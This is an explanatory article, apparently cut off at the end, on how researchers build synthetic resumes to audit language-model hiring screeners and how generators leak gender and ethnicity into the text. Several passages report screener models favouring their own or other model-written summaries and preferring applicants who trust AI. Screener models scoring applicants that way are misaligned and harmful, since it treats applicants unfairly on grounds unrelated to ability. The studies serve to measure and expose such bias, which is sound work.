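For the first part, the researchers sampled real survey respondents aged 18 to 44 who worked in the occupation. They used a second survey, which follows households over many years, to estimate the typical years of work experience for each kind of person. They then drew each person's experience from values around that estimate and capped it at the person's age minus 18, so a 30-year-old has at most 12 years. They took names from Social Security and census records.

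As a shortcut, the formula bases first names on gender and age but not race, so a Black woman and a White woman of the same age draw from the same list of first names. Only the surname and, less directly, the state and qualifications indicate race. In this data set, Lakisha is no more common among Black applicants than among White ones, although correspondence audits rely on that difference.

*PopResume* then used fixed rules to turn the attributes into 60,884 resumes for five occupations, to avoid uncontrolled variation from a language model. Language models only scored the resumes. The paper acknowledges that rules miss the finer detail of real careers and writing styles.

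### Real careers with official job descriptions

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, April 2026) started from whole careers instead of separate attributes. It used OpenResume, a data set of about 3,000 artificial candidates built from anonymised real resumes. OpenResume lists each candidate's jobs in order and the months spent in each, but not what the person did there.

The missing descriptions came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their typical tasks. OpenResume uses European occupation codes, so the researchers first converted these to American ones. They converted 77 percent of the job titles and kept the 2,413 candidates whose entire history they could convert. They gave each occupation one fixed title, chosen from those that workers report using. Under each job they then put four task descriptions copied word for word from O*NET: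 one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social.

They repeated the draw with five random seeds, producing five sets of about 1,000 resumes. The sets contain largely the same careers with different tasks. They required at least two jobs per person and four usable tasks per job, which left 1,073 careers covering 232 job titles. Of these careers, 883 appear in all five sets.

GPT-4o-mini and three openly available models summarized these resumes, none of which were written by a language model. The resumes carried names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. Two of the four models also acted as screeners. The resume text was identical for all eight names, so differences between summaries could come only from the name or from chance.

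This control narrows the range of people represented. Only about a third of the original candidates remain, and the filters did not remove people at random. They removed everyone with only one job, and they were more likely to remove people with long careers, who are more likely to have held an occupation that cannot be converted. Every job includes one managerial task, which makes junior and senior jobs look slightly more alike. The resumes also don't show candidates boasting or underselling themselves, because they all describe work in the same official language. Nghiem and colleagues expect real resumes, whose style varies with the applicant's background, to produce more bias than theirs.

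### When the text differs from the attributes

A researcher could give the same careers to a language model and ask for livelier descriptions. But a screener sees only the text, so the attributes follow the target distribution only if the text states them faithfully. Suppose a program gives a share p of candidates a career gap. If the generator mentions a share s of these gaps and invents gaps for a share f of the other candidates, then

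share of resumes showing a gap = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 0.2, s = 0.7 and f = 0.02, the share is 0.14 + 0.016 = 0.156. In the researcher's file, 20 percent of candidates have a gap, but the screener sees a gap for 15.6 percent.

The error is worse if it differs between groups. Suppose 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women have an employment gap, and the generator includes 90 percent of the men's gaps but only half of the women's. Even if it adds no false gaps, 18 percent of men's resumes and 10 percent of women's will show one. A screener that penalises gaps would then appear to favour women.

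The other weakness is that the generator has to fill in every attribute that the researcher leaves out. An invented example shows how many there are. Suppose a program draws these values in December 2026:

| Attribute | Value | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Payroll clerk | Yes |
| City | Columbus, Ohio | Yes |
| Education | Associate degree in accounting | Yes |
| Experience | 6 years | Yes |
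| Career gap | 14 months | Yes |
| Gender | Woman | No, a program adds a name later |

The prompt asks for "a short resume for a payroll clerk in Columbus, Ohio, with an associate degree in accounting, six years of experience and a 14-month career gap" and tells the model to leave out the name. The output might look like this:

> **Payroll Clerk, Columbus, Ohio**
>
> Detail-oriented payroll professional with six years of experience.
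>
> **Senior Payroll Clerk**, Midwest Freight Partners, August 2022 to present. Run the biweekly payroll for 450 employees. Cut payroll errors by 30 percent. Train new clerks.
>
> **Family care leave**, June 2021 to August 2022.
>
> **Payroll Clerk**, Lakeview Medical Group, September 2018 to June 2021. Processed timesheets and answered employees' questions.
>
> **Associate degree in accounting**, Columbus State Community College, 2017.

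All five attributes in the prompt appear in the text, but the model has invented a good deal more:

- both employers and their industries
- a promotion to senior clerk
- the 450 employees and the 30 percent fall in errors
- experience of training other people
- the college and the graduation year, which suggests someone of about 30
- family care as the reason for the gap, which some readers will take as a sign that the applicant is a woman

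It has also made a mistake. The summary gives six years of experience, but the two jobs add up to just over seven, so a screener that calculates experience from the dates will get a different value from the one the program drew.

Nobody chose how these invented details are distributed across 1,000 resumes. If the model gives almost every candidate a promotion, the test will include almost no candidates whose careers have stalled. The researcher can add promotions, employer size and the reason for the gap to the table, but the model will still invent other details, because a resume always contains more than the table specifies.

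Leaving gender out of the prompt, as in this example, helps because the model then cannot vary the employer by gender. A program can assign names at random afterwards. The details the model invents will still make the test data differ from the real population, but on average they will be the same for women and men.

### A base resume and its variants

When researchers make variants of a finished base resume, all the variants contain the same invented details. Castleman and colleagues varied the qualifications this way. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had GPT-5.6 write 14 base resumes, each for a different job, and made 15 versions of each, or 210 in all. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the job descriptions and the pairs of resumes to check whether the candidate who was meant to be stronger really was.

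Yashwant and colleagues published the most detailed pipeline for creating demographic variants of resumes in August 2026. ManpowerGroup, the staffing company behind it, has an interest in showing that candidate-matching software can pass an audit. The company shares the code, prompts and resumes with outsiders only on request and after a review.

The pipeline writes the candidate's qualifications and identity in separate steps. First, the generator writes base resumes with no name, age, photograph, nationality, religion or disability. The prompt specifies some candidates who fit the job and some who do not. Researchers include the unsuitable candidates to detect a screener that raises the score of everyone in a particular group, which a test with only suitable candidates would miss.

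In the second step, the generator receives each base resume word for word and writes the variants. The prompt requires it to keep the skills, experience and suitability for the job and to add only the requested signals. Models sometimes responded with a question about whether the request for protected characteristics was intentional, so the pipeline automatically answers that the candidates are fictitious and the purpose is an audit. Another model then translates the resumes. The published example has 100 base candidates for each of 5 jobs and gives each candidate 10 treatments, counting the neutral version, for a total of 5,000 entries to rank.

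In Yashwant and colleagues' table of treatments, every variant differs from the base resume in two to four characteristics, although they say that each variant changes only one. The variant whose rank moved most, by an average of 5.3 places among 100 candidates, describes an older woman with a disability, so we can't tell which of the three characteristics caused the movement. Eight of the nine variants also add a second language, English or Arabic, which is a qualification in many jobs.

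The base resume isn't clearly neutral either. The instructions rule out any sign of identity, but the same table codes the base as a young French man who lives near the job, speaks only French and has no disability. This matters because comparing a woman's resume with a man's measures the effect of gender, while comparing it with one that gives no gender also measures the effect of mentioning gender.

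Yashwant and colleagues do not simply trust the generator to preserve qualifications. For a sample of pairs, they calculate the qualification drift, which is the absolute difference between the variant's and the base's similarity to the job description:

drift = | score(variant, job) − score(base, job) |

But the score comes from the screener under test, and the audit uses the same difference to measure bias. If a variant loses three points, the generator may have dropped an achievement or the screener may be penalising disability, and the formula gives the same result either way. To tell which happened, someone has to compare the two texts without the screener, as the experts did for Roy and colleagues. Yashwant and colleagues compared some of their resumes with real ones for the same role, but describe this as a rough check and leave proper validation to later work.

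### Swapping a name or rewriting the text

The simplest way to avoid drift is to create the variants without the language model. A program can copy the payroll clerk's resume and change only the name, as Gao and colleagues did with their profiles.

A name is a weak signal of race and gender, and real resumes contain others, so researchers who want stronger signals often ask a model to write them. Seshadri and colleagues kept the main text fixed and had Command-R add awards, volunteering and clubs to suit a stated race and gender. In their published example, two applicants for a product manager job have resumes with the same main text. Latoya Williams volunteers for Black Girls Code and belongs to a Black students' association, while Heather Williams volunteers for Girls Who Code and co-founded a club for women in technology. Founding a club suggests more initiative than joining one, so a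 screener could prefer Heather for a reason other than race. One pair is not enough to tell whether Command-R does this regularly, but researchers can no longer be sure that the two resumes are equally strong, as they can when they change only the name.

If the model rewrites the entire resume for each group, every sentence can change in this way. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a data set with deliberate changes of this kind. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote three versions of each base resume, one in factual language, one that played down achievements and one that stressed leadership and strategic impact. The researchers used these versions to test whether language models could still judge the candidate's seniority. In a bias test, the same change in tone between a man's and a woman's version would look like a difference in seniority.

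Rewritten text also varies by chance. Nghiem and colleagues generated each summary twice under the same name and measured how much the wording of the final, evaluative sentence changed. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a different name had changed that sentence a lot, running the model again with the same name had also changed it a lot. A researcher who rewrites each resume once per group could easily mistake this chance variation for an effect of the group.

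### Controls on a rewrite

When the signal is an attitude, researchers can't just swap a name, because an attitude takes a sentence or two to express. In April 2026, Mao, Guo and colleagues tested whether screeners prefer applicants who trust AI (*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*). From 2,484 real resumes, they kept the 566 with an introductory paragraph of 50 to 500 words and no mention of AI. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote only that paragraph, in four versions. The applicant trusted AI in the first, was sceptical of it in the second, used it without strong views in the third and did not mention it in the fourth.

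The prompt contained several controls:

- **Facts:** Keep every skill, job and achievement, and invent no employers, qualifications, dates or figures.
- **Extent:** Make the smallest possible change, preferably one sentence or one or two short clauses.
- **Length:** Stay within 20 percent of the original.

The researchers also kept the tone professional in every version. The sceptical version emphasises checking and human oversight and does not attack AI, so that a screener would not simply be reacting to negative language. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to reduce chance variation.

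GPT-4o was also one of the seven screeners. It saw each pair in both orders and preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one by 81 points (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses). GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, so a general preference for its own text cannot explain the gap. The gap was smaller for newer screeners, at 56 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

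These controls are much stricter than an instruction to rewrite the resume for a different person, but they still leave gaps. GPT-4o assessed whether its own rewrites expressed the right attitude, but not whether they kept the original facts.

The prompt also allowed one or two general sentences about how the applicant works. The description GPT-4o received for the version without strong views mentions documenting assumptions and keeping work traceable, habits that many employers value whatever they think of AI. Gemini 3 Flash preferred this version to the trusting one by 34 points, and Mao and colleagues suggest that some screeners may have seen it as stronger or more strategic. If so, the rewrite changed how capable the applicant seemed, even though the prompt preserved every job and qualification.

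## What biases does the model write into the resumes?

Without the strict controls that Mao and colleagues used, a generator can give different groups different jobs and qualifications. If it writes weaker careers for women, a screener's lower scores for those resumes may be accurate. A researcher who looks only at the scores will then mistake the generator's bias for the screener's.

### Resumes written from a name alone

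In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten resumes for each of 32 names, 320 in all. They used four names for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and chose names that were unlikely to suggest an immigrant. The prompt gave the name, said that the person was applying for a position in the United States, and asked for education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates, but did not mention an occupation. The researchers read every resume and recorded its contents.

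Women's resumes had about 16 months less work experience than men's, after allowing for differences between individual names. The gap appeared in every group except Asian names. Women's jobs were also less senior on average, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. GPT-3.5 gave most of the engineering and computing jobs to men and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs to women, which may explain some of the gap in experience. No candidate with a Black name had an engineering job.

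The evidence on signs of immigration is stronger. GPT-3.5 listed Spanish on 65 percent of the resumes with Hispanic names. It mentioned language skills on 45 percent of those with Asian names, usually an Asian language such as Mandarin or Japanese. Resumes with White and Black names usually did not mention languages at all. Fifteen resumes with Asian names included work or study in Asia, and a few with Hispanic names included both work and study in Mexico. No resume with a White or Black name included work or study abroad. One resume for a Hispanic woman stated that she held a green card.

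Many Hispanic Americans speak Spanish, so listing it is not an error in itself. But a screener may treat a second language as a qualification and a foreign degree as a drawback.

The resumes were otherwise nearly all alike. Every candidate's highest degree was a bachelor's. Graduation years ran from 2010 to 2022, with a median of 2018, and 94 percent of the resumes included an internship. Armstrong and colleagues looked for career gaps that might suggest maternity leave and found no difference between women and men. Most of the gaps fell between internships, so they looked more like time spent studying than parental leave. None of the jobs were in manufacturing, transport, health care or public administration.

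The limit of three jobs may have encouraged short careers, but it does not explain why nobody had a master's degree or had gone straight from school to work. Comparing men's scores with women's would not reveal this lack of variety, because it affects both groups' resumes.

Armstrong and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to screen ten existing resumes that careers staff at the University of Pennsylvania had reviewed. When they asked for an overall rating, the model scored resumes with White names 0.8 to 1.1 points out of 100 higher than those with names from the other groups. Two other prompts, about interviewing and hiring, produced no significant racial gap. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the model showed more and larger biases when writing resumes than when scoring them. Months of experience and points out of 100 are not directly comparable, but a model can give similar scores to resumes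 with different names and still write different work histories for those names.

### Six newer models and 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tests much newer models. The study comes from Bocconi University in Milan, where Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had described an earlier version, modelled on correspondence audits, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In the plan that Elass registered publicly in May 2024, the prompt says that the job seeker is a woman, says that the job seeker is a man, or gives no gender. Language models both write the resumes and screen them.

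The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), an account for the Russian site SecurityLab. If the 35,280 resumes were split evenly across the models and the 98 American occupations, each model wrote 60 per occupation.

The randomly assigned gender changed what the models wrote. Women's resumes more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and a willingness to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to identify the gender given in the prompt. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two equally common genders. Bot Mutiny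 notes that this figure applies to the experimental texts and does not measure how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

When models scored the candidates, the gap between men and women depended on the occupation. In occupations where women hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men, or about 2 points lower than a man who scores 75. Where women hold more than 80 percent of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. The average gap across all 98 occupations was close to zero.

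An audit's average is the gap in each occupation weighted by that occupation's share of the resumes:

average gap = Σ (share of resumes in occupation k) × (gap in occupation k)

A researcher's choice of occupations can determine which gender a screener appears to favour overall. Suppose an audit covers ten occupations, with the same number of resumes for each, and the gap for women is −2.7 percent in mostly male occupations and +2.7 percent in mostly female ones. With five of each, the average gap is 0. With eight mostly male occupations and two mostly female ones, it is (8 × −2.7 + 2 × 2.7) / 10 ≈ −1.6 percent. With two mostly male and eight mostly female, it is about +1.6 percent.

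Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School who commented on the study for SMC España, thinks this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. That explanation fits much of what Cruz and colleagues found in Mexico, where GPT-4o tended to favour men as truck drivers and women as nurses and primary school teachers. It is less convincing for the results of An and colleagues, whose five models all favoured women on average. Cancelling alone would produce that result only if the jobs in that study were mostly ones that women hold. Differences between models and prompts probably matter too.

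The researchers also simulated the first round of selection. In occupations where women hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, the 2.7 percent gap in scores made women 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass that round.

To find the source of the gaps, the researchers gave the models the same document and changed only the stated gender. The scores changed, so gender itself affected them. The generators' wording also affected the scores. A woman applying for a mostly male job could therefore lose points both for how a model described her and for being a woman.

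When the prompt included detailed information about education and experience, men's and women's resumes became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking a model to be gender-neutral changed little, while asking it to favour women raised their scores by more than 20 percent, regardless of occupation. Researchers who want comparable resumes for men and women will probably get better results by specifying career details than by telling the generator to be fair.

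The models' salary recommendations also depended on how the prompt conveyed gender. When it stated the gender outright, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6 percent lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. When a first name conveyed gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 tended to recommend more. Few American resumes state the applicant's gender, so results from explicit labels may not apply to resumes that give only a name. The experiments were all in English and did not follow any real hiring decisions.

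### How a German word reveals gender

The PNAS classifier detected gender in the wording of English resumes. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, September 2026) identified the individual words that signaled gender in German ones. The study began as a student consulting project with Chemistree, a German job-matching company. Five small or inexpensive models wrote the resumes: GPT-4o-mini from 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen3. No language model screened the resumes.

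Leininger and colleagues drew 30 questionnaires at random from 3,542 that job seekers had completed. Each contained about 95 ticked answers about skills, personal qualities and preferences, but no name, age, gender, employer or date. The researchers combined each questionnaire with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women, which gave 1,200 resumes per model. They set every candidate's age to 40 and used first names that were common in 1985. Each man shared a surname with a woman, so surnames could not indicate gender. The prompt instructed the model to make realistic assumptions where the questionnaire lacked details.

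The researchers then removed the obvious clues. They deleted the section with personal details and any other mention of the name. German job titles often have masculine and feminine forms, so a program changed *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. It also merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into one artificial word, *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They also removed common function words, reduced each word to its dictionary form and dropped words that appeared in fewer than ten resumes.

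What remained was a list of words for each resume. The researchers gave each word a weight that rises with how often the resume contains it and falls with how many resumes contain it:

weight = number of uses × (ln(1,200 / number of resumes containing the word) + 1)

A word that appears in every resume has a weight of 1 per use, and a word that appears in 120 of them has a weight of about 3.3. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up these weights after multiplying each by a coefficient, and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt contained a man's name:

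P(man | text) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)))

Here x is a word's weight, rescaled so that all words have the same spread; c is the word's coefficient, and b is a constant. A positive coefficient means that the word suggests that the resume is a man's. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, leaving only the most informative words. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed about five words on average.

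The researchers trained the classifier on 80 percent of the profiles and tested it on the other 20 percent, repeating this with 30 different splits. They kept all 40 resumes from each profile on the same side of the split, so the classifier could not do well by recognising a career it had seen in training. In the table, AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man's resume as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's resume. A value of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart.

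| Generator | Gender, accuracy (%) | Gender, AUC | Ethnicity, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 0.900 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 0.915 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 0.683 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 0.754 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7 | 0.686 | 56.6 |

For the Qwen figures, the model drew each token from its 20 most likely options. Raising that number to 64 lowered the accuracy for gender by about two points for each model size.

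The most informative word was *Fachkraft*, which means a skilled worker or specialist and applies equally to women and men. In all 30 splits, the classifier selected it as a sign of a woman's resume for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen3-8B. Its average coefficient for GPT-4o-mini was −0.991, so an increase of one standard deviation in the word's weight multiplied the odds that the resume was a man's by exp(−0.991) ≈ 0.37. For Gemini the coefficient was −1.541, which multiplied the odds by about 0.21.

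The neutral word *Fachkraft* reveals gender because the models used a different word for men. GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, literally "specialist man", for a man and *Fachkraft* for a woman. The program had merged *Fachmann* and the rarer German word *Fachfrau* into *Fach-mann/-frau*, which would have hidden the difference if the model had used *Fachfrau* for women. Because it seldom did, both the merged word and *Fachkraft* still indicated gender. A generator that follows the advice to use inclusive language for women, but not for men, produces this pattern.

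A researcher could merge *Fachkraft* with the other two words, but word choices also differ between generators. The typical word in Gemini's resumes for men was *Profi*, short for "professional". Qwen3-8B's resumes for men more often contained *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented). Leininger and colleagues recommend leaving the name out of the prompt when using a model to write a resume.

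Lists of stereotyped words would have missed the problem. Leininger and colleagues also counted words that earlier research associates with assertiveness and with care for others, and found no consistent difference between men and women across the models. The PNAS researchers did find that kind of difference in English. One possible reason for the different results is that a prompt with about 95 facts about a candidate's skills and preferences leaves the model less room for stereotypes. The PNAS result for detailed prompts is consistent with this explanation. But the two studies also differed in language, models and how the prompts conveyed gender, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the explanation is right.

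### What thirty profiles can and cannot support

Each model wrote 1,200 resumes from only 30 profiles of people's skills and preferences. Each test used six profiles, or 240 resumes. If those resumes were independent, an accuracy of 82.5 percent would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, since √(0.825 × 0.175 / 240) ≈ 0.025. But the 40 resumes from each profile share the same skills and kind of work, so the uncertainty is larger. Repeating the split 30 times makes the result depend less on which profiles are in any one test set, but it adds no new profiles.

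Even so, the gender result for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini is too far above 50 percent to be due to chance in how the data were split. The exact figures are less certain, because another 30 profiles could give a different accuracy. *Fachkraft*, for example, suits a warehouse worker or a laboratory technician better than a company director. The sample is also too small to show whether resumes for some occupations reveal gender more than others, an obvious question given the PNAS results.

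The result for ethnicity needs more caution. The classifier used very few words, and the researchers chose the simplest version whose performance was within one standard error of the best. That rule is useful for finding strong, stable signals, but it tends to discard weak ones. The words it picked make sense. For GPT-4o-mini, the most common was *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), mainly in entries listing Turkish as the candidate's native language. For Gemini, it was *Austausch* (exchange), often in phrases about intercultural exchange. So the models sometimes treated people with Turkish names differently, but too rarely for this classifier to use.

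By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found many signs of immigration in 2023 output from GPT-3.5. The newer generators may be less prone to add them, but the prompts also differed. Theirs let the model invent the whole career, while the German prompts supplied most of the skills. Either the generators or the prompts could explain the different result.

Human-written resumes reveal gender too. In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, a University of Melbourne team reported that women used more verbs that give an impression of low power, such as "assist" and "learn". Machine-learning models could still identify gender from the CVs without names or pronouns. A set of generated resumes with no trace of gender would therefore be unrealistic. The traces in generated resumes are an artefact when they come from the generator's habits rather than from how women and men describe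 themselves. Determining whether *Fachkraft* is an artefact requires checking how often German women and men use it in resumes they write themselves.

### Splitting a score gap into signal and text

When a generator writes one resume for a woman and another for a man, the resumes differ in both the demographic signal and the text. To separate the two effects, the researcher has to put a man's name on the text written for a woman and have the screener score that version too.

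Suppose a woman with the text written for a woman scores 72. A man with that same text scores 72.5, and a man with the text written for a man scores 75. If S(name, text) is the score, the total gap splits like this:

S(man, man's text) − S(woman, woman's text)
= [S(man, woman's text) − S(woman, woman's text)] + [S(man, man's text) − S(man, woman's text)]
= (72.5 − 72) + (75 − 72.5)
= 0.5 + 2.5 = 3

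The first bracket measures the screener's response to the name, since only the name changes, and the second measures its response to the text in the same way. In this example, the generated text accounts for 2.5 of the 3 points and the name for the other 0.5. A researcher who reported a three-point bias against women's names would therefore overstate the screener's response to the name sixfold.

The remaining combination, a woman's name on the text written for a man, shows whether the two responses simply add up. If they do, she scores 74.5. Suppose instead that she scores 73.5:

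| | Text written for a woman | Text written for a man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | 72 | 73.5 |
| Man's name | 72.5 | 75 |

Now the better text adds 1.5 points to a woman's score but 2.5 to a man's. This could happen if the screener rewarded assertive wording more when it came from a man. The split between signal and text then depends on whether the name or the text is changed first. Changing the name first gives 0.5 points for the signal and 2.5 for the text, as before. Changing the text first gives 1.5 for each. Researchers can report both results or average them, which gives 1 point for the signal and 2 for the text, but they need all four scores to see that the order matters.

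The two parts can also have opposite signs. A screener that adds 2.5 points for a woman's name and subtracts 2.5 for the text a model writes for women has a total gap of zero. Gaps can therefore cancel within a single job, as they can between occupations. Self-preference, a screener's preference for text written by the same model, need not create a gender gap when one model wrote both texts, because it can raise both scores equally.

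How to interpret the part of the score gap that comes from the text depends on how the texts differ. Suppose a screener adds 1.5 points for each year of experience. The 16 months missing from women's resumes in the GPT-3.5 experiment would lower their scores by 2 points, but the screener would not be at fault, because it scored the experience listed. If the two texts differ only in using *Fachkraft* or *Fachmann*, a 2-point gap is hard to defend, because the choice of word doesn't reflect the candidate's ability. Most generated resumes probably fall between these cases. For example, a sentence about helping colleagues describes a real quality, but the model may have included it only because the candidate was a woman.

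Rewriting resumes can strongly affect how candidates rank, even when their identities stay the same. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) used three openly available models to rewrite real resumes for job postings in eight occupations. The screener ranked resumes by their similarity to the posting. After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had changed. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences contained something that the original resume did not support. Replacing or removing this content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in similarity, but more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the top five. The study did not compare demographic groups, but it shows that checking the facts in a generated resume does not rule out an effect of the wording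 on the screener.

An audit of a screener only needs to measure the response to the signal, but applicants who use a language model to write their resumes are affected by both parts. The PNAS study measured both.

### Recoverable gender and unfair scores

Many employers try to prevent bias by removing names before screening. In the example where the two parts add up, that would eliminate the half-point response to the name, but the 2.5 points from the text could remain. Leininger and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that simple anonymisation of the finished document does not fully remove demographic information.

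Leininger and colleagues also note that recoverable gender does not by itself show that a screener treats anyone unfairly. Their classifier learned from hundreds of examples labelled "man" or "woman", and its only task was to find words that separate the two. A screener has a different task and may give *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* the same score. A classifier could therefore identify gender perfectly even if the screener's scores showed no gender gap. Leininger and colleagues call leakage a prerequisite for bias later in the hiring process, and whether it leads to bias depends on the screener.

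The objection is right, and researchers can test it directly by removing the names, having the screener score the texts written for women and for men from the same profiles, and comparing the averages. The PNAS study is more informative here than the German one because it measured scores as well as recoverability, and it found that the wording affected the scores. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment, screeners also reacted to indirect clues such as hobbies and languages.

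A classifier that performs close to chance does not show that scores are fair either. Suppose a generator adds a certain phrase to 5 percent of women's resumes and to no men's, and the screener takes off 20 points whenever it appears. Women then score 0.05 × 20 = 1 point lower on average. The best classifier based on this phrase would label resumes that contain it as women's and the rest as men's. With equal numbers of women and men, it would be right about all of the men and 5 percent of the women, an accuracy of 52.5 percent. That is close to the 52.1 percent for ethnicity in Gemini's resumes, yet each woman whose resume contained the phrase would have lost 20 points.

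## Does it matter which model wrote the resumes?

The model that writes the resumes can change a test's result even if it describes women and men the same way. A screening model may score a resume higher because it wrote that resume itself. Some models may also make a candidate's qualifications easier to spot than others. Separate studies have measured these two effects, and their results seem at first to conflict.

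### Do screeners prefer their own writing?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 resumes from the resume-building site LiveCareer, written by job seekers in 24 fields before language models came into wide use. Nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, each wrote a new opening summary for every resume. Each model received the rest of the resume but not the original summary, and had to write 30 to 80 words.

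The same nine models then acted as screeners. Each saw two summaries of one candidate in random order, one by a person and one by itself, and had to name the stronger. It did not see the rest of the resume or a job description. Xu and colleagues define self-preference as the difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(screener picks its own text) − P(screener picks the other text)

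The screener always picks one of the two summaries, so an even split gives 0. GPT-4o's figure was 97.6 percentage points, so it picked its own summary in 98.8 percent of pairs. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. The smallest model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, had no clear preference.

A gap like this is not necessarily a bias, because the model may simply write better summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the gap for summaries of equal quality, by which they mean how clearly and fluently a summary presents the same candidate. Their regression predicts which summary the screener picks from who wrote it and from measured features of the text:

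log(odds of being picked) = β₁ × (1 if the screener wrote it, otherwise 0) + effects of the text features

The features include length, long words, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the resume. For GPT-4o, β₁ was 2.305, so if two summaries have the same features, the odds that GPT-4o picks its own are e^2.305, or about 10 to 1. It would pick its own 91 percent of the time and the other 9 percent, a gap of 82 points. The five largest open and commercial models in the table below all still had gaps of at least 67 points, as did GPT-4o-mini.

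As a second check, 18 people compared summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B still picked their own summaries in pairs where people had preferred the human-written one. Only three people judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each, so this check is much smaller than the main experiment.

The new summaries may also have won because they contained more information. In one published example, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly, analytical person who wants a job in customer service. GPT-4o's version adds two languages, a degree and four previous jobs, all taken from the rest of the resume. A screener that sees only the summaries learns more about the candidate from GPT-4o's version. The regression's similarity measures only partly capture this difference.

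Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly in another version of the experiment, where they gave the models the human summary and told them to improve the wording without adding or removing facts. The table shows, in percentage points, how strongly seven of the screeners preferred their own version to the human one.

| Screener | New summary | New summary, equal text features | Polished summary, equal text features |
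|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |

The preference shrank for every model in the table, most of all for GPT-4o, but it remained large for most of them. Extra information therefore explains only part of the original result.

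### Their own writing, or any model's?

A screener that prefers its own text to a person's might favor any model's text equally. To test this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B compare their own new summaries with each other's. With controls for text features, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points and to LLaMA's by 15.5. LLaMA showed no clear preference for its own summaries over either model's. GPT-4o showed none for its own over LLaMA's, and it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 18 points. When the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality instead of text features, none of the three models showed a statistically significant self-preference.

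GPT-4o preferred summaries polished by LLaMA to its own by 25 points, and those polished by DeepSeek-V3 by 21. LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 also preferred their own summaries to GPT-4o's, by 33 and 23 points. All three screeners rated GPT-4o's summaries lowest, which looks more like a shared preference than self-preference. Most of GPT-4o's 82-point preference for its own summaries over human-written ones is therefore probably a preference for model-written text in general.

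Research outside hiring has moved towards stricter definitions of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts only how much more likely a model is to pick its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give it. All eight models, including two Qwen models whose answers came last overall, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

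Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Their models scored selections instead of written answers, which left little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled. With labels, models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Resumes are closer to the medical answers because they are prose, but they are seldom labelled with the model that wrote them.

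### What a preference does to a shortlist

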